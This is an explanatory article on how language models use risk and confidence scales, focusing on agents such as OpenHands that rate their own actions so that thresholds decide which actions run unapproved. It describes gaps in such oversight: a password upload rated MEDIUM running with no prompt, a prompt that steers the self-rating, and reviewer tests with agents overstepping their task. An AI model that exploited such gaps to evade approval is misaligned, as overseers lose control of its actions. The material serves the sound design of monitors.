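# How language models use risk scales: favoured numbers, compressed ranges, coarse scores and ambiguous labels

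## How a model's risk rating decides whether an action runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It proposes an action, such as a file edit or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), receives the result and proposes the next action. Some actions can destroy files or leak secrets, but people who must approve every step soon stop reading what they approve. Some developers therefore have a model rate how risky each action is, and ordinary software uses the rating to decide whether the action may run. The model picks its rating from a risk scale, a fixed set of numbers or words. Language models use these scales in peculiar ways that can change which actions run, even when the model fully understands the action.

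*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, handles risky actions. A security analyzer rates each action LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN, and a confirmation policy uses the rating to determine whether the user must approve the action first. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and lists "what runs, what asks, what is forbidden" as one of seven things that the designers of any such system must decide. The simplest agent in the sample uses only limits on cost and the number of steps.

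### One command from proposal to execution

Suppose the user wants to free some disk space and the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, a command that deletes a folder of temporary files without asking for confirmation. OpenHands requires the model to fill in a `security_risk` field whenever it calls a tool, so the model writes its rating in the same output as the command. In the sample call on the *Security* page of OpenHands' technical documentation, the rating for this command is HIGH. The agent software extracts the rating and stores it with the action, and the analyzer later returns the stored rating without having a second model check the command.

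The agent rates the risk of its own actions, although OpenHands' documentation is not quite consistent about this. A setup guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, lists the use of "a separate LLM" among the analyzer's features. But the technical page rules out any extra model call, and the reference for programmers describes an analyzer that returns whatever level the model set, or UNKNOWN if the model set none.

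ConfirmRisky, the confirmation policy built for this purpose, then compares the rating with a threshold. The software stops any action rated at or above the threshold or sends it to a person. The default threshold is HIGH. Our `rm` command is rated HIGH, so the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the command. After a rejection, the agent may try something safer. If the model had rated the command MEDIUM, it would have run immediately.

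| Rating | Actions that OpenHands lists under it | ConfirmRisky with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | reading files, listing folders, searching | runs |
| MEDIUM | editing or creating files, API calls | runs |
| HIGH | deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | waits for approval |
| UNKNOWN | complex commands, ambiguous operations | waits for approval |

Trouble is most likely in the MEDIUM row. For example, a command that uploads a file of passwords to an outside server deletes nothing and needs no special privileges. It takes the form of an API call (a request to another program or online service), and the list puts API calls under MEDIUM. If the model follows the list and writes MEDIUM, the upload runs without a prompt for approval. The OpenHands setup guide describes MEDIUM as "review recommended", but the default policy provides no review. An operator can lower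 the threshold to MEDIUM, as the guide suggests for security-sensitive settings, but then every file edit also waits for approval, and editing files is much of what a coding agent does.

Another solution is to change the level descriptions, the prompt text that defines each point on the scale. OpenHands places this text in the agent's standing instructions and lets operators replace it. One sample replacement in the guide raises network access to HIGH and also assigns HIGH to any transfer of data to the outside. A model that followed those instructions would stop the password upload, even though the command and the model's information about it would be the same.

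A self-rating is text that the model generates, and other text can influence it. The guide's demonstration script asks the agent to print "hello world" and, in the same message, to mark that harmless action as high risk. OpenHands warns that attackers can manipulate the model too, and it also offers analyzers that match fixed patterns such as `rm -rf`. When an operator combines several analyzers, OpenHands uses the highest rating.

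OpenHands' documentation gives different defaults in different places. It presents ConfirmRisky as the default policy, with HIGH as the default threshold. But according to OpenHands' *Terminal (CLI)*, the terminal program asks for approval of every action unless the user switches on the model-based analyzer. The specification of the programming interface lists NeverConfirm as the policy for a new conversation, which lets every action run. Turning on an analyzer does not change the policy, so an operator who sets only the analyzer may collect ratings that have no effect on what runs.

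### What the levels and numbers mean

Developers who want finer distinctions than LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH can ask the model for a whole number from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, or for a probability. A system can also use both numbers and words. For example, OpenHands can call GraySwan's Cygnal, an outside monitoring service that returns a numerical violation score, and then convert that score to LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH using cut-offs that the operator can adjust.

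Word levels form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. OpenHands defines LOW as less risky than MEDIUM and MEDIUM as less risky than HIGH, but it doesn't define how much riskier HIGH is than MEDIUM, or whether the step from LOW to MEDIUM is the same size. UNKNOWN is not part of the order, and comparing it with another level produces an error, so ConfirmRisky needs a separate setting for it.

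On an interval scale, the distances between numbers have meaning as well as their order. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. A 0-to-100 risk rating is an interval scale only if the step from 20 to 30 represents as much added danger as the step from 80 to 90, and asking a model for a number does not guarantee this. Averaging five ratings of the same action assumes equal steps, but ranking actions requires only order. Comparing a rating with a fixed threshold of 50 also requires only order, but whoever chose 50 in advance assumed that the model would rate dangerous actions above it.

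A probability has a clearer meaning than a score or a label. If a model gives each of a hundred actions a 20% chance of causing harm, about twenty of them should cause harm, so one can in principle check the estimates by counting how many do. A risk score of 70 out of 100 can't be checked this way unless the prompt says what 70 stands for.

A rating's meaning also depends on whether the scale measures severity (how bad the harm would be) or likelihood (how probable it is). OpenHands sorts actions mainly by the type of operation (reading, modifying, deleting), which reflects severity more than likelihood, but only roughly. The sample command gets HIGH for deleting a cache that most programs can rebuild. Other scales grade likelihood, such as the rubric in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses "certainly not", "possible" and "likely" for the risky outcomes of an agent's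 tool calls. A model asked for a single "risk" rating has to combine severity and likelihood without being told how to weigh them.

When losses can be measured in money, the standard way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. An action with a 90% chance of wasting $5 of computing time has an expected loss of $4.50. One with a 1% chance of destroying records worth $50,000 has an expected loss of $500, more than a hundred times as much. A model could defensibly rate both MEDIUM, because the first loss is likely but small and the second is large but unlikely. The calculation needs numbers, so ratings such as "likely" and "severe" can't be multiplied until someone assigns values to them.

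### Thresholds and separation

An invented example is enough to define the usual measures of how well ratings separate dangerous actions from benign ones. In it, a model rates nine actions from 0 to 100. The four dangerous actions get 95, 85, 60 and 30, and the five benign ones get 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

At any threshold, the detection rate is the share of dangerous actions the software stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign actions it stops. Together, the two rates are called the operating point.

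| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 30 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also interrupts users more often. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed danger could do and how much interruption users will tolerate, so the ratings can't determine it. The scale does, however, determine how many thresholds are available. With OpenHands' three ordered levels, a threshold of LOW stops every action that has a rating, so only MEDIUM and HIGH can stop some rated actions and let others run.

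AUROC sums up the separation without committing to a threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the curve on which all the operating points lie. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous action has a higher rating than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the dangerous action has the higher rating + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

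The example has four dangerous actions and five benign ones, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The dangerous actions rated 95 and 85 each outrank all five benign ones, for 10 points. The one rated 60 outranks four and ties with one, which counts as half, for 4.5. The one rated 30 outranks three, for 3. The total is 17.5, and 17.5 ÷ 20 = 0.875. Perfect separation would give 1, and random ratings would give 0.5 on average. The tie changes the result only slightly here, but ties matter much more when many actions share a score.

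AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it is robust to changes in scale but can't show whether a particular threshold works. If the same model had halved every rating, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the highest rating would be 47.5 and a threshold of 50 would stop nothing. A good AUROC therefore means that a useful threshold may exist, but the one in the configuration file may not be useful.

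Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and has to request permission for actions outside it. A separate reviewing agent can answer these requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. These figures suggest an operating point of roughly 90% detection and 1% false alarms. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, and because a user's approval is weak evidence that an action was benign. The paper notes that users approve commands they do not fully understand.

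The reviewer either approves or denies an action, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that operators make the reviewer stricter or more lenient by editing the written policy it applies. A numerical scale can give operators more control, because they can change the cut-off without editing the prompt, but only if the model spreads its ratings across the scale.

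A low false-alarm rate matters because most actions are harmless. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied 7. At the 20% false-alarm rate of the middle threshold above, the reviewer would have denied about 140 of the 720, nearly all needlessly.

### Misjudgement and scale-use artifacts

A dangerous action can score below the threshold because the model misjudged it, for example by mistaking a password file for a log or missing that a script it is about to run empties a database. Changing the scale won't correct such a mistake, but more context or a stronger model might. Trębacz and colleagues found in their tests that more powerful models were better at detecting risk.

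A model can also distinguish a dangerous action from a benign one but give both the same rating. For example, a model might compare two uploads, one of a public test report and one of the password file. When asked which is more dangerous, it picks the password file every time and gives the right reason. When asked to rate each from 0 to 100, it gives both 85, so any threshold will stop both or neither. This is a scale-use artifact, a pattern in ratings that comes from how the rater uses the scale and not from the things rated.

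Changing only the scale, while keeping the model and the actions fixed, can help show whether the problem lies in the scale or in the model's judgement. If the ratings then separate the actions better, the scale was probably at least part of the problem. If the model confuses the same two actions on every scale and in direct comparison, it is more likely to be misjudging them. The test can't fully separate the two causes, because the model has no finished rating that exists independently of the scale. A new format, such as separate questions about severity and likelihood, may lead it to examine the action more closely as well as to report more precisely.

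Four artifacts matter most for risk ratings. Researchers have measured them mainly in ratings of other things (a model's confidence in its answers, the quality of a text, clinical cases), so their size in ratings of agent actions is mostly inferred.

Clustering occurs when a model gives a few favoured ratings, such as 85 or 95, far more often than neighbouring values. Raising the threshold from 86 to 94 may then change nothing, while raising it to 96 lets a large batch of actions through. Compression occurs when ratings span a narrower range than the items warrant, with low cases rated too high and high cases too low, so dangerous actions may never reach a threshold near the top. Scores are coarse when the model uses fewer levels in practice (the effective granularity) than the scale offers (the nominal granularity), so that dangerous and benign actions end up with the same rating. Verbal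 labels, such as "low risk" or "unlikely", may stand for a very different probability when the model uses them than the person who set the threshold intended.

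## Why ratings pile up on a few numbers

Clustering is the easiest of these artifacts to detect, because it only requires counting how often a model gives each number. Dai and Wang (2026) did this in detail in *Beyond 0–100*, where language models answered test questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models didn't rate actions, so an agent's risk ratings may cluster more or less than these confidence ratings did, or on different numbers. But in both tasks, the model reads something and picks a whole number, and whoever uses the number has to decide how much to rely on it.

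### Confidence on a scale of 0 to 100

Dai and Wang tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and a large and a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba. They took questions from three standard test sets. They sampled 1,000 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and gives four choices per question. GSM8K supplied 1,319 multi-step maths problems, and TruthfulQA supplied 817 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

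After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Dai and Wang required whole numbers because, in pilot runs without that rule, about 8% of responses contained decimals or ranges such as 85–90. They ran the models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next piece of text, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one.

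Each of the six models gave its three most common ratings in 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the ratings, although only 21 of the 101 numbers are multiples of five.

The count of distinct values still makes the ratings look more varied than they are. Gemini used 17 different numbers, but most of them hardly ever. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of choices is, takes this into account:

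H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of ratings that fall on a given value, and the sum runs over all the values the model used. A model that always answered 95 would have an entropy of 0 bits. Equal use of two values gives 1 bit, four gives 2 bits, and all 101 gives 6.66 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally used values that would produce the same entropy, which is one measure of effective granularity. Dai and Wang report entropies from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, which correspond to about 1.9 to 3.7 levels on a 101-level scale.

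| Model | Commonest value (share of answers) | Share of the three commonest values | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) | Effective levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 3.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3, large | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3, small | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
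| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

When the six models gave their most common rating, they were right less often than it implied, by 10 to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, and the small Qwen model was right on 71% of the answers it rated 100. Repeating a rating isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model that had a 95% chance of being right on each of half the questions should rate all of those answers 95.

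Models also gave the same number to sets of questions that differed in difficulty. When Gemini gave a confidence of 100, it was right 83% of the time on MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 75% on TruthfulQA. Each model's most common value was the same on all three test sets, but that value was 90, 95 or 100 depending on the model. This suggests that the favoured value depends more on the model than on the questions. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore work very differently for another. With a cut-off of 92, for example, GPT-5.2's most common value would be above the threshold, while that of either Llama model would be below it.

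### Figures that cannot all be right

Dai and Wang also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than dangerous actions from benign ones. They report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures for the same model.

Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all its answers, so a rating of 100 gives almost no information about whether an answer is right. And because 100 is the top of the scale, a right answer can at best tie with the wrong answers rated 100.

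Suppose there are 1,000 answers that match the published averages, so 780 are right and 220 are wrong. Gemini gives 684 of them a rating of 100, and about 540 of those are right and 144 wrong. That leaves about 240 right and 76 wrong among the other 316. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives 780 × 220 = 171,600 pairs. As before, a tie counts as half.

| Rating of the right answer | Rating of the wrong answer | Pairs | Most they can contribute |
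|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 100 | 540 × 76 = 41,040 | 41,040 |
| 100 | 100 | 540 × 144 = 77,760 | 38,880 |
| below 100 | 100 | 240 × 144 = 34,560 | 0 |
| below 100 | below 100 | 240 × 76 = 18,240 | 18,240 |

The contributions add up to 98,160, and 98,160 ÷ 171,600 is about 0.57. This is a ceiling, because the last row assumes that, among answers rated below 100, Gemini rated every right one above every wrong one. Rounding in the published percentages could raise the ceiling to about 0.6, but not to 0.79.

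Averages over three test sets can sometimes hide a legitimate explanation, so the ceiling is worth calculating for each set separately. Using the figures in the paper's appendix, the ceilings are 0.58 for MMLU, 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, so their average cannot reach 0.79. The small Qwen model, whose most common value is also 100, has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its ceiling is 0.64 on the averaged figures and at most 0.71 on any single set, but Dai and Wang report 0.74.

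The test is inconclusive for the other four models. When the most common value is 90 or 95, correct answers can still score above it, so having many answers tied at that value limits the AUROC less. GPT-5.2's figures, for example, would allow an AUROC of up to 0.93, and the reported value is 0.88.

Some of the reported entropies are also too low. Gemini gave one value 68.4% of the time, two others 23.7% of the time, and everything else 7.9% of the time. Grouping values can only lower the entropy, yet these three groups give 1.16 bits, more than the reported 0.95. Gemini therefore had at least 2.2 effective levels, not 1.9. The difference is small in practice, but the AUROC comes from the same table. The figures for each test set show a similar shortfall, as do the averages for both Qwen models. The accuracies in that table are also 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the averages of the appendix's figures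 for the three sets.

The current version of the paper neither corrects nor explains these discrepancies. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the arithmetic. If the AUROC is wrong, Gemini's confidence is much less informative than the paper claims, and the clustering is as bad as reported. If the AUROC and the share of 100s are both correct, Gemini must have been right on at least 89% of the answers it rated 100, which would make it only about half as overconfident at that value as Dai and Wang found.

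The discrepancy most weakens the paper's claims about the quality of the ratings. Its main finding, that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100, rests on a measure called meta-d′, which Dai and Wang define as comparing the shares of right and wrong answers rated above a cut-off. Gemini rated about 65% of its wrong answers 100, which is above any cut-off. To reach the reported value, more than 96% of the right answers would also have to be above the cut-off, with no more wrong answers above it. That is mathematically possible, but Gemini's ratings would have to separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly below 100, while a rating of 100 barely separated them. The comparison of scales therefore needs independent confirmation.

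### The same habit in other experiments

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) also found clustering. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, they asked Qwen3-32B, another model in Alibaba's family, to classify short texts and state its confidence in each label. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that are either positive or negative, the model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

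On three other tasks, including sorting questions by topic and judging products, the same model used 11 or 12 different values. On average across all four tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of the ratings. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and both models showed it whether or not they reasoned before answering.

Merdjanovska and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 for Qwen3-32B's stated confidence, averaged over the four tasks. This is also closer than Dai and Wang's higher values to what one would expect from ratings with so many ties. It makes those values look less typical, but it can't be used to correct them because the questions and models are different.

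Researchers had noticed this pattern earlier in ratings of text quality. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Across 64,000 ratings, the most common scores were 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at round numbers such as 70 and 80. Neighbouring numbers such as 92 were rare. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60.

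The ratings in that experiment cluster at a few numbers and leave the lower part of the scale empty. The clustering is stronger evidence of an artifact, because it is very unlikely that thousands of summaries would deserve a 90 or a 95 while hardly any deserved a 92. The lower part may be empty because few of the summaries were bad enough to deserve a 40, or because the models were reluctant to give one. A histogram of the ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

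In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) prompted a model to grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 and found that it strongly preferred multiples of five. The most common grade was 65, which they say was also the strongest preference in their experiments with other datasets and criteria. But 65 was not a leading value in the summary or confidence ratings, so this preference does not hold for language models in general. All of these experiments show a preference for multiples of five, but the most common multiple varies.

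### Where the preference for round numbers comes from

Dai and Wang propose that ratings pile up on round numbers because those numbers are common in training text. A language model generates text in tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word or a number, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If people write "95% sure" far more often than "94% sure", a model trained on their writing will tend to give 95 a higher probability than 94 when it rates its confidence. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so even a small lead for 95 makes it the answer every time.

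To look for such a preference, Dai and Wang examined the five most probable tokens at the point where Llama 4 Maverick and the large Qwen model wrote their ratings on MMLU. Multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability among those tokens for Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen. The main alternatives to 95 were therefore other round numbers, such as 90 and 100, rather than 94 and 96.

A second test supports the same conclusion. If rounding came only from always choosing the most probable token, it should largely disappear at temperature 1, where the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. On MMLU, the share of multiples of five fell only from 94.2% to 88.1% for GPT-5.2, and from 88.7% to 81.4% for Maverick. Entropy rose by less than a third of a bit for both models. Raising the temperature therefore does little to make any single rating finer.

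Both tests find the preference in the model's probabilities, but neither shows what caused it. Dai and Wang did not count the numbers in any training text or test whether training on text with different number frequencies changed a model's favourites. Their evidence is correlational, and part of it is close to circular. A model that nearly always writes multiples of five must give them high probabilities, because those probabilities determine its output. Dai and Wang also report correlations of 0.93 and 0.91 between the probability on round numbers and the share of round ratings. But they do not say which data points they correlated, and two points, one for each scale, would always give a perfect correlation.

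How often a number appears in a particular kind of context, such as a statement of confidence or a grade, must matter more than how often it appears in text overall. Numbers such as 10 and 50 are presumably more common than 95 in ordinary text, yet the models rarely gave them as confidence ratings. Stureborg and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, pointing out that academic grading also tends not to use the range from 1 to 60. A model that has learned from school grades might treat 60 as a fail and mark everything acceptable above it. This would explain why the lower part of their scale was empty, although they did not test the idea.

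People prefer round numbers too, so models may have learned this preference from human judgements in their training text. Round numbers in a question can evidently also affect a model's choice, even when it isn't choosing a number. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how often a stock made a loss, and asked which of two stocks to invest in. The probability of choosing the loss-making stock had peaks where the stated percentage was a multiple of ten, although it should have fallen steadily as the percentage rose from 0 to 100.

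Another possibility is that the model rounds because it has no finer judgement to report. A person who can't tell a 93% chance from a 94% chance has good reason to say "about 95". Dai and Wang's token analysis offers some support for this. The probability on multiples of five was lower on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, dropping to 67.3% for Maverick and 69.8% for Qwen. They attribute the drop to the smaller supply of familiar round numbers, but multiples of five make up slightly more of the short scale (5 of 21 values) than of the long one (21 of 101). Rounding to steps of 5% would produce the drop, because each point on the short scale is worth 5% of the range. A model that rounds this way can answer 19 out of 20 where it would otherwise answer 95 out of 100, and 19 is not a multiple of five. Rounding would not explain all of the remaining preference, because multiples of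 five still get far more than their share of the probability.

Merdjanovska and colleagues' work makes it possible to check how much information the rounding hides. They kept the probabilities of the digits instead of only the digits that the model wrote, and computed an average:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Here d runs from 0 to 9. In an invented example, the model writes 95, but the tens digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the units digit had a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. The average is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. It would have been 95 if both written digits had had a 100% chance, so two answers with the same written rating can receive different scores. The formula is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent.

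On the film-review sentences, this method turned eight distinct values into 630, and on the product task it turned 11 into 2,227. Yet the AUROC averaged over the four tasks rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Most of the recovered variation therefore had little to do with whether the answer was right, which fits the idea that these models make few distinctions finer than their rounded scores. The extra values can still help in placing a threshold, but the method needs token probabilities, which many model providers do not reveal.

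Later training, in which developers use human feedback to shape a model's answers, may also contribute. Dai and Wang did not compare models before and after this stage, which would help separate its effects from those of the original text. Training small models on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers appear would test the frequency explanation more directly.

The favoured values differ between tasks, so an operator can't take them from these experiments, but can find them without knowing their cause. Confidence ratings clustered at 90, 95 and 100, ratings of summaries at 90 and 95, and ratings of essays at 65. Risk ratings of shell commands could cluster at 20 and 85, or at other values. Dai and Wang recommend inspecting the distribution of confidence ratings before interpreting them, and the same precaution makes sense for risk ratings. An operator could plot a few hundred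 ratings from the model and prompt in use to see whether a threshold of 90 stops one of the large clusters or lets it through.

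## Compression toward the middle of the scale

A histogram can show which values a model favours, but it can't show compression, because the items may not deserve a wider range of ratings. To detect compression, researchers need reference ratings of the same items that they trust more, usually from people. The studies in this section had models rate clock drawings, school essays, stereotypes and hateful comments, but not an agent's actions.

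### Compression, pile-up and shift

Suppose three models rate four actions whose true risks are 20, 50, 84 and 90 out of 100. Each model distorts the true risk by a fixed rule.

| True risk | Compression: 50 + 0.5 × (true − 50) | Pile-up at the top: 100 − 0.3 × (100 − true) | Uniform shift: true − 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 76 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 85 | 35 |
| 84 | 67 | 95 | 69 |
| 90 | 70 | 97 | 75 |

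All three models rank the actions correctly, so their AUROCs are the same. But a threshold of 80 stops different actions for each model. The compressing model scores an action with a true risk of 90 at 70, and one with a true risk of 100 at 75, so no action reaches the threshold. With the second model, the threshold stops an action of middling risk. With the third, it stops only actions whose true risk is at least 95.

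The calibration slope helps to tell these patterns apart. To find it, one plots the mean rating against the reference rating and fits a straight line:

mean rating = a + b × reference rating

The slope b is the average number of points the rating rises when the reference rises by one point. It is 1 for the uniform shift, 0.5 for the compressing model and 0.3 for the pile-up, so a slope below 1 shows that the ratings span too narrow a range, but not that they are compressed toward the middle. That depends on where the rating equals the reference, because ratings are too high below that point and too low above it. The point is at 50, the middle of the scale, for the compressing model and at 100 for the pile-up. Most of the summary ratings that Stureborg and colleagues collected are between 70 and 100, so they look more like a pile-up than like compression toward the middle.

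Poor judgement can also lower the slope. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation between the ratings and the reference, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings and divided by that of the reference. A model that uses the whole scale, and whose ratings vary about as much as the reference, will therefore still have a slope of about 0.5 if its correlation with the reference is only 0.5.

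### Clock drawings

The most detailed evidence of compression comes from a medical test in which clinicians ask a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, then score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). A distorted drawing can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 such drawings from a survey of older Americans. The set had 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 available drawings with a score of 0. Because the set was balanced, a model's scores wouldn't cluster in the middle just because most of the drawings were mediocre.

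Each model received a short description of every score but no scored examples. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained vision models on other drawings from the same survey, paired with their human scores.

GPT-5 erred toward the centre of the scale in 34.0% of its ratings, compared with 25.6% for the best trained model. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1 and only 34 a score of 0. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4 and only 22 a score of 5. It still did well by the usual measures, coming within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, against 91% for the trained model.

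GPT-5's calibration slope was only 0.049 lower than the trained model's, a difference of about a quarter of a point over the whole range from 0 to 5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.096, which barely excludes zero.

Errors at the ends of a 0–5 scale can only go toward the middle. GPT-5 made 141 errors on drawings that humans scored 0 or 5, and these account for about 70% of its errors toward the middle. Any inaccurate rater would produce some of this pattern, even one with no preference for middle scores.

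The same limit applies to the trained model, so the two can still be compared. But GPT-5 also made more errors in total. The mean error is the share of ratings that are off by at least one point, plus the share off by at least two, and so on. GPT-5's mean error was 0.67, and 8% of its ratings were off by two or more. Its squared errors imply that errors of three or more were rare, so about 57% of its ratings were wrong. The same calculation gives about 42% for the trained model, whose mean error was 0.52. Roughly six in ten of each model's errors therefore went toward the centre.

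Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can distinguish between the drawings but tends to avoid extreme scores. They note that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, so it could use the top score, yet it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5. This is weak evidence that it avoids extreme scores. A model that could tell the two groups apart but avoided the top score would give few 5s, and most of them would go to drawings that people had scored 5. GPT-5 gave 5s to both groups at about the same rate (the difference between 22 and 26 is well within chance). It may have been unable to distinguish a 4 from a 5 as the human scorers did.

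Scores at the bottom of the scale support their argument better. Of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, GPT-5 gave 34 a 0. Of the 100 that people scored 1, it gave only 2 a 0. It could clearly tell many of the 0s from the 1s, but it seems to have applied a stricter standard for a 0 than people did. This could reflect reluctance to give the lowest score, or a strict reading of "not recognizable as a clock", which would rule out a 0 for any drawing with a hint of a clock face.

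The other models' scores differed more from the human scores. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5. Zhang and colleagues also treated any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so the scores work like the alarms in earlier sections, except that a low score triggers the alarm.

| Model | Impaired drawings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vision model | 91% | 15% |
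| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% |

The cut-off lies above the middle of the scale, so compression would push good drawings below it and cause false alarms. A general shift toward lower scores would do the same. These rates alone can't show which of the two affected Gemini and Claude.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern of errors in 386 drawings from Thailand, and it persisted when they changed the prompt. They also cite earlier reports that language-model judges avoid extreme scores, but such reports can group different patterns together. For example, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows a judge favouring a score of 4, which can happen without compression toward the middle.

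### Essays and regression to the mean

Automated essay grading may also compress scores toward the middle. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) reports that two grading systems that saw no example essays correctly scored only 7.7% and 11.5% of the essays that people had given a 5, the second-highest score. They often gave these essays a 3 or 4. The paper describes this as regression to the mean, but a grader that is too strict with every essay would also underrate the best ones. One of the systems capped the overall score when it found a serious flaw, which probably made it underrate essays more.

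A larger audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), distinguishes strictness from compression. It had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points above the human graders, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Despite these differences in strictness, every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, because correlation ignores uniform shifts. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a pass mark chosen for the older version would have failed many more students under the newer one.

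The gap between model and human scores also depended on the quality of the essay. Across all the essays, the twelve models averaged about 88 points below the human graders. They averaged 62 points above the graders on the fifth of essays with the lowest human scores and 216 points below on the fifth with the highest. After adjusting for the overall 88-point difference, the models' scores were about 150 points too high on the weakest essays and about 128 points too low on the strongest, which looks like compression toward the middle.

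However, regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even with perfect judges, because extreme human grades are partly the result of random errors that a second grader wouldn't repeat. Suppose that 100 essays all deserve 600, and that a careless human grader gives half of them 500 and the other half 700. A perfect judge gives every essay 600. Anyone who sorts the essays by the human grades will conclude that the judge overrates weak essays by 100 points and underrates strong ones by the same amount.

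Sunkavalli tested whether careless grading alone could explain the apparent compression, using four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored independently. He sorted the essays by the first person's scores and compared the models' scores with the second person's, whose errors hadn't affected the sorting. If careless grading were the only cause, the compression should disappear. He also compared the two people's scores in the same way to check that the method didn't create compression by itself.

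The provider had withdrawn one model, but the eleven that remained all still showed compression on two of the four sets, while the human comparison did not. The third set showed no compression. On the last set, which consisted of long narratives, the pattern reversed, and the models scored better essays relatively more generously. The compression was therefore real in some cases, but it depended on the essays and the scoring guide. Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 points as upper bounds.

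He also tried to correct the scores. The models' typical error on the ENEM essays was 191 points uncorrected. He used 100 human-graded essays to choose a constant to add to each model's scores, which reduced the error to 160. Stretching the scores as well reduced it only to 154, a further reduction too small to be reliable.

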